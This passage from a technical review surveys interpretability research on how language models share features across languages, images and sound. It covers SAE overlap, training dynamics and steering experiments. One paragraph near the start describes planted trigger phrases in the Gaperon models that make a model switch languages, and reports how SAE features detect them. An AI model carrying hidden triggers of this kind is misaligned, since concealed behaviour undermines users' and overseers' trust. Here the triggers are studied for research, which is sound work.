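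*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different sizes within one family, Gaperon, a series of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. One made-up phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. At each layer, the researchers looked for SAE features that reliably detected each phrase. In the 1-billion-parameter model, none of the 10 layers they could compare had a feature that detected both phrases. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers did, with a mean overlap of 0.370.

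The two related models differ clearly, but in an unusual kind of sharing. Both phrases are invented, appeared in English prompts, and tell the model to change language. A feature that detects both may represent something like "switch language now" rather than a concept expressed in French and German. The researchers also tried a 24-billion-parameter version but could not train its SAEs reliably, so the comparison again covers only two sizes.

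*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes it possible to compare Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B. The team uses SAE features to detect toxic text in several languages and tests whether features found in English transfer to the others. This adds useful evidence because toxicity is less concrete than the nouns and opposites in most other tests. Successful transfer would suggest that the features are not tied to English, but it would not by itself show that the larger model shares more features across languages.

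The two models' dictionaries also differ in size, with about 32,000 features per layer for Qwen3-1.7B and about 64,000 for Qwen3-8B, in both cases 16 times the length of the vectors they describe. Since larger dictionaries tend to give lower overlap, a direct comparison could understate sharing in the 8B model. Using the same number of features for both would not make the comparison neutral, because the 8B model's dictionary would then be smaller relative to its vectors.

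### Where size fails to predict sharing

Gidi and colleagues found that sharing between languages did not rise consistently with model size. They compared the attention heads involved in subject-verb agreement in five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three Qwen2 models and two Gemma 2 models. In some families, the languages' circuits became more alike as the models grew, but in others the similarity levelled off or changed only a little, which suggests that size is not the main cause of sharing. A model's accuracy at conjugating verbs did not reliably predict how similar its circuits were, and further training to follow instructions caused no consistent change in similarity.

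Comparing five model sizes from one family is a better test than comparing two. But grammatical agreement is a single task, and a small model may already have all the circuitry needed for it. Sharing could still grow with size for rarer or more abstract concepts.

Karne repeated the Serbian comparisons on Gemma models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using dictionaries of the same size for all three. In each model, changing the script had less effect than changing the language, and texts that shared only their meaning overlapped well above the baseline. The 1B model gave noisier results, but it evidently had features for meaning that worked in both English and Russian. Cyrillic's disadvantage also grew in later layers at all three sizes. These results describe the pattern of sharing, so the amount of sharing could still rise with model size.

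Comparisons between model families can be misleading. In this study, the average overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B. The larger model's higher overlap may not be due to its size, because the SAEs for the Llama model came from a different project, had twice as many features and were trained differently, any of which could have lowered the Llama figure.

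The differences between families are even larger in Bogdanov and Huang's study. They had five models solve grade-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages. They then measured how many of the 128 features active on a solution in one language were also active on a solution in another. The ranges below cover the layers they examined in each model.

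| Model | Parameters | Active features shared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 13–51% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% |

Among these models, family predicts feature sharing far better than number of parameters does. Three models of nearly the same size had very different results, while the two Qwen models had similar results despite differing in size. In both Qwen models, sharing rose towards the later layers, and the smaller model reached the higher maximum.

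However, the figure for Gemma doesn't show that it shares more meaning between languages than Qwen does, because no baseline from unrelated problems was subtracted. About 90% of Gemma's active features were the same whichever problem it was solving, probably because many of them respond to any worked maths solution. As a result, copying in values from a different problem disrupted the model about as much as copying them from the same problem in another language.

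Llama's figure, by contrast, may be too low. The model wrote a separate solution in each language, and the researchers compared tokens at equal distances from the end. Two hundred tokens before the end, the English solution might be adding two prices while the Russian one is still restating the question. The Llama and Phi results also come from only about 60 problems each, compared with 151 and 202 for the Qwen models. Since Karne found overlap well above the baseline in a different Llama model, 4–6% overlap is weak evidence that Llama uses separate features for different languages.

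The features that the five models shared most consistently were those that marked the ends of sentences or introduced the final answer. This may help explain why sharing rises late in the Qwen models, while in Claude it falls towards the output. Maths solutions end similarly in every language, often with the same digits, so the last layers may need less language-specific processing.

### What can be said about size

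The evidence supports only the claim that some larger models share more between languages than some smaller ones. The comparison in Claude supports this most directly, because it used ordinary paragraphs and found the largest increases in sharing where similar spelling could explain the least. The comparison in Gaperon also supports this, but it concerns planted triggers. Neither study separates the effect of size from the effects of other things that can change with it.

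Small models can share features substantially. Gemma-3-1B does, and so do the 12-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, which have fewer than 200 million parameters. Sharing can also increase without a larger model. In the Qwen series, the ratio rose between generations while the number of parameters stayed about the same. How well a model has learned its languages may matter more than its size. If so, larger models would often share more because they tend to learn more from the same text, especially in languages with little text.

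Testing whether larger models share more features would take a series of models that differ only in size, with the same training text and tokenizer. Researchers would need to measure overlap on texts of equal length, subtract a baseline for each model, and repeat the count with dictionaries of fixed size and with dictionaries that grow with the model. If the trend appeared with both kinds of dictionary, it would be much harder to attribute to the dictionaries. Until then, the "more than twice" figure describes one pair of Claude models and can't be used to predict how much a larger model will share.

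## Why training makes languages share features

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token correctly, and most passages are in a single language, so nothing directly rewards the model for using one feature for both "dog" and "chien". Researchers have proposed four main reasons why models share features anyway: languages have some words in common, some documents mix languages, the model processes every language with the same parameters, and a model with limited capacity may do better with one representation of a concept than with several.

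### Words that several languages have in common

Names, numbers and loanwords are often written the same way in different languages. Researchers call these shared strings anchor points. If "Paris" is the same token in English and French text, a model can use what it learns about the word in one language when it processes the other. It might then also represent the surrounding words in the two languages similarly.

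The early evidence comes from multilingual BERT, a Google model trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. BERT models learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Researchers tested for shared representations indirectly by training such models on English examples of a task and then testing them in another language, which they call transfer. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) also tested how well an English-only BERT could find names in other languages by relying on word pieces those languages share with English. It scored lower on languages that shared fewer word pieces with English, and near zero on those written in other scripts.

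K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the common pieces. They shifted every character of English Wikipedia to a different code to make "Fake-English", which has English grammar but no characters in common with any other language. They then trained BERT models on Fake-English plus Spanish, Hindi or Russian. The main test was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Transfer was only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points worse than with real English. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar average loss of 1.1 points for French, Russian and Chinese.

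Sentence structure mattered more. When K and colleagues shuffled the words of the training sentences, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1%. When they kept only the target language's word frequencies, accuracy was 34–36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

By 2020, shared vocabulary looked like a minor cause of shared features. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for 24 models similar to GPT-2, each trained on English and one other language. The table gives the models' XNLI accuracy in the second language after they were trained on the task in English.

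| Study | Second language | Some tokens in common | No tokens in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and colleagues | Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Wu, Conneau and colleagues | Chinese | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| Kallini and colleagues | Spanish | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| Kallini and colleagues | Chinese | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| Kallini and colleagues | Arabic | 61.3% | 32.9% |

It isn't clear why the results disagree. BERT's training replaces some words with random ones, which may come from the other language, so even a BERT with separate vocabularies can be trained on a little mixed text. Training length could also matter, but Kallini and colleagues did not test whether longer training would have brought their separate vocabularies together.

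The researchers varied which tokens the languages shared. For Arabic, keeping the half with the most similar meanings gave 61.1% accuracy, against 49.4% for the half with the least similar meanings, even though tokens with similar meanings make up only 10–20% of the text. For Spanish, the two halves worked about equally well. If shared tokens helped only by linking similar meanings across the languages, tokens like "pie", which is a dessert in English and a foot in Spanish, should have helped less. Perhaps shared tokens also help by making the two languages harder to tell apart.

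### Text that mixes languages

In Chinese and Arabic text, the most useful tokens shared with English were often English words. To predict an English product name in the middle of a Chinese sentence, a model has to connect a Chinese context to an English word, and a feature that works in both languages would help.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues tested the effect by creating mixed-language text, replacing at most 15% of the words in each batch with dictionary translations. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.1% in Chinese, but by only 0.4 points in French. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, similarly replaced some hidden words with close equivalents from other languages. Accuracy rose from 57% to 61% in German and from 45% to 54% in Hindi.

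In both experiments, the language less like English gained more. But the researchers deliberately inserted words with matching meanings, which is a much stronger signal than an occasional English phrase on a Chinese web page. So the experiments don't show how much naturally mixed documents contribute to sharing in a large model.

### The same parameters for every language

Training on a French sentence changes parameters that the model also uses for English. If the vectors for "chien" and "dog" are already somewhat alike, what later layers have learned to do with "dog" partly works for "chien" too. Training can then improve the model's predictions by making the vectors more alike, which takes less new learning than building a separate French circuit.

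Wu, Conneau and colleagues tested how much sharing layers matters by giving each language its own copy of the lower layers in an eight-layer BERT. With three separate layers, XNLI accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points. With six, it fell by an average of 22.6 points, and accuracy on Chinese was 37.4%, close to chance. Part of this drop may have come from the test itself, because the researchers trained only the remaining shared layers on the English task.

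They also compared BERT models that had no parameters in common, each trained on one language. Using matching words or sentences, they looked for the rotation or reflection W that minimises

‖WX − Y‖

where X and Y contain the two models' vectors for the matching items. A single W brought the vectors close enough together to find many translations and to transfer some tasks. Separate training on different languages therefore produces representations with similar shapes. Joint training may have much less to do than it seems, since it mainly has to line them up.

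### Limited capacity

Suppose a model has to represent 10,000 concepts in five languages. It would need 50,000 features if each language had its own set. If the languages shared features, it would need 10,000, plus a few to track the language, not counting the word-specific features at either end of the model. A model without room for every feature would therefore do better with shared ones.

On this account, a model with spare capacity should share less across languages. Dufter and Schütze tested this prediction with very small BERT models trained on a simple English New Testament and a copy of it with different token numbers. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its vectors matched words and sentences with their counterparts. The small model scored 0.70 and a much larger one scored 0.58. The gap was larger when each language also had its own vectors for word positions: the small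 model scored 0.30 and the larger one 0.01.

Two of their other results also limit what capacity can explain. Reversing the word order in one language cut the small model's score to 0.01, although every word kept the same neighbours. Training on different halves of the book, so that no sentence appeared in both languages, cut the score to 0.25. Limited capacity apparently produces little sharing unless the languages are easy to align.

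The simplest version of the capacity account also fits poorly with results from larger models. K and colleagues found that more parameters helped transfer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features than a smaller model. Larger models usually learn from more text, so they may still lack room for everything in it. But sharing could also help a model with plenty of room, because a shared feature improves with examples from every language. Either the saved room or the extra examples could explain an increase in sharing during training.

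### What changes during BLOOM's training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for signs that a model first learns languages separately and then compresses them into a shared representation. They used BLOOM's released checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. They studied BLOOM-560M in most detail and repeated the main measurements on the 7.1-billion-parameter version. They also trained their own 257-million-parameter model on 16 languages to get more frequent checkpoints.

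They first trained a classifier to identify the language from the vector of one random token. When BLOOM-560M had been trained for 1,000 steps, the classifier did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, then rose over the next few layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. Martins and Dunn found no such differences between layers in Llama 3.2 1B, perhaps because they averaged over all the tokens in a sentence.

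Riemenschneider and Frank found more direct evidence by studying 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each concept and language, they collected sentences with and without the concept and ranked the model's neurons by how well their activity distinguished the two. Early in training, the rankings had little in common between languages. By the end, any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons, with the most overlap in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

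A sixth of 500 is about 83 neurons, so the two sets share 83 of their 917 distinct neurons, an overlap of about 0.09. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, because the model has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons. However, the sentences in other languages were machine-translated from English, which may make the agreement somewhat too high.

Riemenschneider and Frank then held the 500 best neurons for a concept at their typical activity and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes led mainly to Spanish text about earthquakes. By step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes but usually in English. Neurons found with Swahili sentences did not lead to Swahili text at any checkpoint.

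This appears to be a drawback of sharing. The neurons become useful in more languages, but they no longer indicate which language the concept came from, and the model defaults to the languages most common in its training data. With a Spanish prompt, other features could still keep the output in Spanish, so the experiment doesn't show that BLOOM gets worse at Spanish. It also doesn't test whether limited capacity caused the change, which would require training models that differ only in size.

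Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features instead of neurons in BLOOM-1B. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would give dictionaries that are hard to compare, so they trained a crosscoder, which uses one list of features for several checkpoints at once. For checkpoint c, it approximates the model's vector as

h(c) ≈ z₁d₁(c) + z₂d₂(c) + … + zₙdₙ(c)

Each feature has the same strength z at every checkpoint but a different direction d at each. The checkpoints came after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training, and the vectors came from the middle layer.

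To measure a feature's importance for subject-verb agreement, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They also calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total importance. For an English-only feature for main verbs, the shares were 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07, so it mattered mostly early in training. A feature for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que", active in five languages, had shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32.

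The researchers counted how many of the ten most important features for number agreement each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the count fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and then rose well above its starting point by 341 billion, although accuracy had hardly changed. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and many of those that Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets.

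The four languages that share the most features use the same alphabet, but they are also related, have similar agreement rules and mostly had more training text. Comparing Arabic with Hindi helps separate these explanations. In a comparison of only the last two checkpoints, Arabic shared more features than Hindi did, even though Hindi is distantly related to English and Arabic is not. Bayazit and colleagues suggest this is because Arabic made up about 5% of the training text and Hindi about 2%.

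The late rise is weaker evidence for shared grammar than the counts suggest. The late features on the researchers' lists of important features for both English and French either respond to punctuation and brackets or do something the researchers couldn't identify. Their data also show that English-only features lose importance while multilingual ones stay important, which is not quite the same as separate features merging.

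### When two languages stay apart

Models often state a fact correctly in one language and get it wrong in another, which is surprising given the many advantages of sharing features. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* using invented languages, so they could control exactly what a model was trained on in each.

Their facts were the cities and years in which imaginary people were born and died. Each language was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, and the two languages shared no template tokens. Names, cities and years were the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages, and others in only one. The researchers trained small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, and then tested them on the one-language facts in the other language. The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the original language, but between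 40% and 100% in the other.

The difference arose early in training. In models that later failed, there was a stage at which vectors for different facts in the same language were more alike than vectors for the same fact in different languages. Blum and colleagues measured the separation with a language unification score,

score = average of [similarity(X, Y) / similarity(X, X)]

where X and Y are the sets of vectors for one fact in the two languages. If two versions of a fact in the same language have a similarity of 0.9 and versions in different languages have 0.45, the score is 0.5. Its correlation with accuracy across languages was 0.97. Some of that correlation must come from the number of facts given in both languages, which raised both measures. A high score also means nothing in an untrained model, where it is about 1 because the vectors don't yet distinguish the languages.

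Blum and colleagues argue that languages stay apart when language identity is both informative and extractable. It is informative if knowing the language helps to predict the answer. Suppose that half of all people in the data were born in Madrid and half in Bern, but 80% of the births described in language A were in Madrid and 80% of those in language B were in Bern. A model that knows nothing about the people can guess correctly 80% of the time just by recognising the language. In information terms,

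I(language; city) = H(city) − H(city | language) ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

where H measures uncertainty. The language is a useful clue before the model has learned where each person was born, so training builds a strong representation of it. Facts learned later then become tied to that representation.

To test this, the researchers added the same number of new facts to a dataset in two ways. One made each city and year equally common in both languages, and the other widened the existing differences in frequency. Models trained on the unequal version were worst at transferring facts between languages. The balanced version improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages, so models don't need translations to share facts.

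In the original setup, any template token identified the language, which made language identity easy to extract. The researchers switched to a character-level tokenizer and compared two versions of the same sentences, one with both languages in lower case and one with the second language in capitals. Transfer was better when both were in lower case. Adding more templates also improved transfer, because it made the languages harder to recognise when no single token identified them.

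Shared vocabulary may therefore connect words with the same meaning, but it also hides which language the text is in. That would explain why even shared tokens with different meanings helped Kallini and colleagues' Spanish model. Blum and colleagues also checked four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For facts that originated in English, vocabulary overlap had an average correlation of 0.69 with consistency between languages. This is only suggestive, because related languages tend to share more vocabulary. For facts that originated in Japanese or Chinese, overlap explained less than 1% of the variation.

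Training the small models ten times longer did not increase sharing, and making them ten times larger or smaller made little difference. In BLOOM, by contrast, sharing kept growing. One possible reason is that BLOOM kept training on new text, while the small models repeated a fixed set of facts. Real languages also share grammar and related meanings, while random templates do not.

### Predictions for images and sound

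None of these experiments included images or sound, so what follows are predictions from their results.

Modality should be even easier to recognise than language, because English and French share an alphabet and many tokens, whereas image vectors match no word and speech often has its own codes. Modality also helps a model predict text, since words for colours, objects and positions are more likely after a photograph than in a legal contract. If Blum and colleagues are right, a model trained on text and images together from the start should develop a strong representation of modality early, and share fewer features between text and images than between two well-represented languages.

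Speech should share more features with text than images do. A transcript contains nearly all the words of a recording in the same order, so developers can easily give a model the same content in both forms. Captions match pictures much more loosely, and image patches have no order that lines up with the words in a sentence. Images and text should therefore share the most features for things that captions often name, such as dogs and beaches, and the fewest for fine texture or exact position. To process speech, a model would still need features for voice, accent and timing that have little use in text.

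Adapters could change these predictions considerably. Developers often train an adapter after the language model has formed its features. If they keep the language model fixed, the adapter can improve the answers only by producing vectors that the existing layers can use. Image features would then reuse text features because the text features formed first, without any pressure on the two to merge. The alignment of separately trained BERT models makes this plausible, though those models all learned from text. Sharing could therefore be higher in a model with a late adapter than in one trained on everything together, even if the second model understands images better.

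Interleaving speech and text in training should increase sharing for the same reasons that mixed-language text does. When a passage switches from speech to text mid-sentence, the model has to use spoken words to predict written ones, and the modality is a weaker clue to the subject. This could be tested by training two models on the same recordings and text, with the switches in only one model's data, and comparing their shared features.

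## One similarity test applied to languages, images and sounds

The semantic hub hypothesis, which Wu, Yu and colleagues first posted in November 2024, is one account of how a single model handles different languages and modalities. It is named after a neuroscience theory in which one brain region (the hub) combines information from regions that each handle one sense (the spokes). In a language model, the middle layers would be the hub and would place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether the inputs are Chinese text, computer code, photographs or recordings.

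Wu and colleagues compared whole vectors instead of features, so they needed no dictionary and could apply nearly the same test to every kind of input.

### The two inequalities

The hypothesis makes two predictions. The first is that matching inputs lie closer together than non-matching ones:

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

For example, x might be a photograph of a dog on a beach, y its caption and u the caption of another photograph. The vectors h all come from the same layer, and sim is cosine similarity. For each layer, Wu and colleagues subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs from the average for matching pairs. A result above zero means the inequality holds on average.

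The second prediction is that the middle layers lie nearer to tokens of the model's dominant language, usually English, than to tokens of the input's own kind:

P(English token | h) > P(token of the input's own kind | h)

The probabilities come from the logit lens. When a model reads Chinese, for example, the lens should give the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself. But the dispute over "thinking in English" showed that a language-neutral concept could produce the same result.

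Wu and colleagues did not test the second inequality on images or sound, because many multimodal models, including LLaVA and SALMONN, have no image or sound tokens to use on the right-hand side of it. Chameleon, a model from Meta, does have image tokens, but each one represents a small patch of a picture and has no obvious English equivalent, so the comparison would be hard to define.

They used a weaker test instead, which checks whether the lens gives a matching English word a higher probability than an unrelated one. This can show that a picture of a dog lies nearer to "dog" than to "chair", but not that it lies nearer to English than to anything visual.

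### Results for each kind of input

| Input | Models | Matching pairs | First inequality | Second inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2, BLOOM | 5,260 translated sentences | Held in the middle layers | Held, except in BLOOM |
| Arithmetic | Llama-2, Llama-3 | 1,123 expressions in digits and in words | Held in the early and middle layers | About equal until layer 25 |
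| Python code | Llama-2 | None | Not tested | Held |
| Images | LLaVA-7B, Chameleon-7B | 1,000 photographs with captions | Held by a small margin | Not tested |
| Sound | SALMONN | 1,000 clips with labels | Held by a small margin | Not tested |

In the graphs, translated sentences score up to roughly 0.25 higher in similarity than unrelated ones. The margin is much smaller for photographs (at most roughly 0.04) and sounds (at most roughly 0.05).

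For languages, too, one inequality can hold without the other. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens even for English input. BLOOM, whose training text is more balanced, had no clear dominant language, and the tokens nearest to its middle layers were mostly symbols. Translations were still closer together than unrelated sentences in BLOOM, so languages can share a space without one dominating it.

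Matching "5+3" with "five plus three" is an easy test, because a model's vectors for "5" and "five" are similar from the start. A harder test used expressions with different numbers but the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", and these were also closer than expressions with different values. For code, Wu and colleagues could not find enough exact English equivalents to test the first inequality, so they looked at 6,923 commas in Python lists instead. After "[1.0, 2.0," Llama-2's middle-layer vectors were closer to the word "and" than to the number that came next. The words "or" and "not" scored lower than "and", so the lens was not simply favouring common English words.

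One version of the study includes a stricter control. The researchers paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation of who did what to whom, then swapped the two names in the notation. This changes the meaning but keeps the same words. The correct notation was closer to the sentence than the swapped one, although in BLOOM the difference was hardly better than chance. The image and sound tests had no such control. A model could pass the image test by matching "dog" and "man" alone, without representing which is chasing the other.

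### Patches of colour and parts of photographs

Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to individual image patches, using plain red, green, blue and black pictures as input to LLaVA. In the middle layers, the share of patches whose closest token was the correct colour word peaked at slightly more than 20%. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but Wu and colleagues call this a toy setting. The average covers 2,304 patches, or 576 for each colour. Some versions of LLaVA use 576 patches for a single picture, so the result may rest on four pictures, none of which contains an object.

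For the 1,000 photographs, they added up the lens probabilities of all the nouns in a caption. The matching caption scored higher than an unrelated one at every layer of LLaVA and in the middle and upper layers of Chameleon. The totals reached only a few percent in LLaVA and less than a tenth of a percent in Chameleon. When they used the name of the object shown in each patch instead of the caption, the right name scored higher in only one middle layer of Chameleon, and that difference was not statistically significant.

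SALMONN's inputs don't line up with particular moments in a recording, so for sound the researchers could only average over the whole clip. The words of the correct label, such as "duck quacking", scored higher than those of a random label, but their probability was only about 0.02%.

### Changing answers with English words

If the middle layers are shared, changing them with an English word should change how the model handles other inputs. Wu and colleagues tested this prediction in five settings.

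| Intended change | Model | Cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More positive or negative Spanish and Chinese text | Llama-2, Llama-3 | 1,000 openings per language | Mostly small shifts |
| A different number in a sum | Llama-2, Llama-3 | 846 | Over 90% success |
| "range(end)" to "range(0, end)" in Python | Llama-2 | 159 | 67% success |
| A different colour in a picture | Chameleon | 48 | Over 80% success |
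| A mammal's sound to a non-mammal's, or the reverse | SALMONN | 1,000 | Shifts in probability, with no success rate |

The researchers tried to change sentiment by applying steering vectors made from "Good" and "Bad" while the model continued a Spanish or Chinese text. Results with the English vectors were mixed, although the researchers call them consistently successful. In Llama-3, positive steering with English words raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159 in Spanish and from 0.178 to 0.179 in Chinese, but scores varied between repeated runs by about 0.02 to 0.04. Negative steering worked better in Llama-2, lowering the Spanish score from 0.144 to 0.097 and the Chinese score from 0.223 to 0.156. In many of the comparisons, English vectors did about as well as vectors from the text's own language, as the hypothesis predicts, but this is weak evidence when neither has much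 effect.

The arithmetic results are much clearer. In "4=1+3", the researchers used vectors from sums written out in words to push the model to write 2 instead of 3. They counted a success only if the model made the sum correct by continuing "4=1+2+1". Wu and colleagues see the added "+1" as a sign that the push changed the model's reasoning. But once the model has written "4=1+2", it can correct the error from the text already on the page, so it might have added "+1" even if the push hadn't changed its reasoning. The change from 3 to 2 is better evidence of a link between digits and words. In the Python test, the researchers added the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end" just after the opening parenthesis, and the model often supplied the missing starting value.

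### What the colour swap establishes

For the image test, Wu and colleagues chose Chameleon because its earlier results were weaker. In a picture that was half red and half green, for example, they replaced the vectors for the red patches with the output vector for "blue" minus the one for "red", from a chosen layer onwards. They then asked the model which two colours the picture contained. The right answer was now blue and green. If the word "blue" had made the model more likely to say "blue" everywhere, it should have disturbed the green half too. At the best layer, the model named both colours correctly in more than 80% of the 48 cases.

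This control rules out the crudest explanation, but the experiment still doesn't show that Chameleon normally represents a blue patch as it represents the word "blue". The researchers replaced the visual vectors with word vectors, so the later layers only needed to read a colour word where a picture would normally be. They might do this even if the model's own vectors for blue patches pointed in a different direction. Copying the vectors for a real blue patch into a sentence about a red object would test the link from image to text. Text can also influence image processing in more practical settings, as the title of *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) indicates.

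In the sound test, SALMONN was given an animal sound and asked "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, the researchers added the output vector for another animal's name minus the one for the real animal's name. This is a better design than asking the model to name the animal, because the added word is not the answer. The probability of "Yes" (relative to "Yes" and "No" together) moved in the expected direction, and moved further as the intervention grew stronger. However, the averages all stayed between about 0.57 and 0.73, so the model still favoured "Yes" on average when the sound came from a mammal and the added name was a non-mammal's. The added word affected the answer, but it seldom seems to have replaced the information from the sound.

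### Closer than random, but how much is shared?

A photograph can be slightly more similar to its own caption than to an unrelated one even if it shares few features with either. Suppose the photograph and both captions each activate 100 features, all equally strong and at right angles to one another. If the photograph shares 5 features with its own caption and 1 with the unrelated caption, the cosine similarities are 0.05 and 0.01. That margin of 0.04 is about what Wu and colleagues found for images, yet 95 of the photograph's 100 features are missing from its caption. The two share 5 of the 195 features active in either, an overlap of about 0.03.

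The margin can also make sharing look smaller than it is. Vectors at one layer usually have a large part that hardly depends on the content. Suppose that content accounts for a fraction f of each vector's squared length. If the content parts of matching inputs have a cosine similarity of r, and those of unrelated inputs have a similarity of 0, then

margin = f × r

A margin of 0.04 could come from a lot of content with little in common (f = 0.4, r = 0.1) or from a little content that is mostly shared (f = 0.05, r = 0.8). For the same reason, the margins of 0.25 for translations and 0.04 for photographs show that the first inequality holds by more for languages, but they don't show that languages share six times as much.

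### A closer look at sound

LLaVA, Chameleon and SALMONN are now old models. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in three newer audio models and criticised the use of whole-vector similarity in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They compared recordings with short descriptions, such as an angry voice with "The speaker feels angry." The descriptions covered emotions, animal sounds, speakers' gender and spoken languages.

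They calculated the similarity of every recording label to every text label. Whether the two labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in similarity for emotion, gender and language, and at most 9.7% for animal sounds. Nearly all the rest came from labels that were similar to everything. Wu and colleagues had tested only non-speech sounds, which may have been the most favourable case for their method.

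Lin and colleagues then listed the 100 or 200 neurons that best distinguished each label from the others, once for recordings and once for text. Matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones in all nine cases that could be tested statistically. Whether the labels matched now explained between 9% and 92% of the variation. Most of this agreement did not show up in the whole-vector test. The lists were still far from identical. In one model, the overlap averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, or about 34 to 45 shared neurons for two lists of 200.

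These neurons also affected the models' answers. Pushing them in a direction calculated only from text made the chosen answer significantly more common than pushing random neurons did in 42 of 72 cases. The push could make Qwen2.5-Omni report "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% without it. For animal sounds, the kind Wu and colleagues had used, the push worked in 12 of 27 cases. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, switching the shared neurons off damaged the relevant task before the others.

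Both exceptions were in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also had the weakest steering results. Its developers kept the language model fixed and trained an adapter, which should encourage the system to reuse text features. But the system also receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech, and it uses a different language model from the other two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the adapter.

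### Which layers should match?

Wu and colleagues compared a photograph and its caption at the same layer. Comparing at the same layer is reasonable for two languages, since both enter the model as tokens and go through the same early processing, but an image has usually been through an encoder first. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image vectors with text vectors from every layer, and finds that image vectors from the input or early layers tend to resemble text vectors from later layers, such as layer 8 or 16. A same-layer test could therefore miss this match at early layers.

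Results from PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model from Google, are consistent with this. In a small test on 100 images, *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) found that the vectors for image patches changed little from one layer to the next through the first ten layers. A rise in similarity between images and text towards the middle layers could therefore come mainly from changes in the text vectors. With two languages, the model may change both sets of vectors to make them similar, whereas image vectors may start close to what the text vectors become in the middle layers.

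Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found a match between text and images as early as layer 1 of Gemma 3 4B. They took the model's vector for a word and centred it by subtracting the average vector for 100 other words, which removed the part common to all of them. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey picture until its own centred vector pointed the same way, and tested whether a separate model, GPT-5, could recognise the result. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and 70% of the seasons in pictures made from layer 1. The hint left only four seasons to choose from, and without it only animals were reliably recognisable. Recognition fell sharply for pictures made from the middle layers, where the hub should be, but the match may still exist there, because the method can fail to find a matching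 picture even when there is one.

Results from the lens are also uneven. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies it to real objects instead of plain colours. Patches of a plate became readable only in the middle layers, as "plate", "white" and "round". For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was already the top word in the earliest layers, while "red" and "glass" appeared later. Three objects are too few to establish a pattern, but they make it unlikely that all visual concepts become readable at the same depth. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026), which uses the lens on multilingual image models, cautions that being able to decode a word doesn't mean the model uses it.

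The first inequality barely holds for images in some newer models. *Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* (2026) compared images with captions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any added training to align them. Matching pairs had an average similarity of −0.006, and the closest candidate was the right one 10% of the time, against 7% by chance. The alignment training raised these figures to 0.676 and 34%. The low starting figures may partly reflect the weakness of whole-vector similarity that Lin and colleagues found in audio models.

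### Similarity without joint training

A model might pass the first test even if joint training on several languages or modalities did little to create the match. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language. After a rotation to align their vectors, copying a vector from an English model into a German one changed the German model's answer to a factual question in 85% of cases. For languages, this extends the earlier finding that a rotation can align separately trained BERT models. It also adds evidence that the aligned vectors can control an answer.

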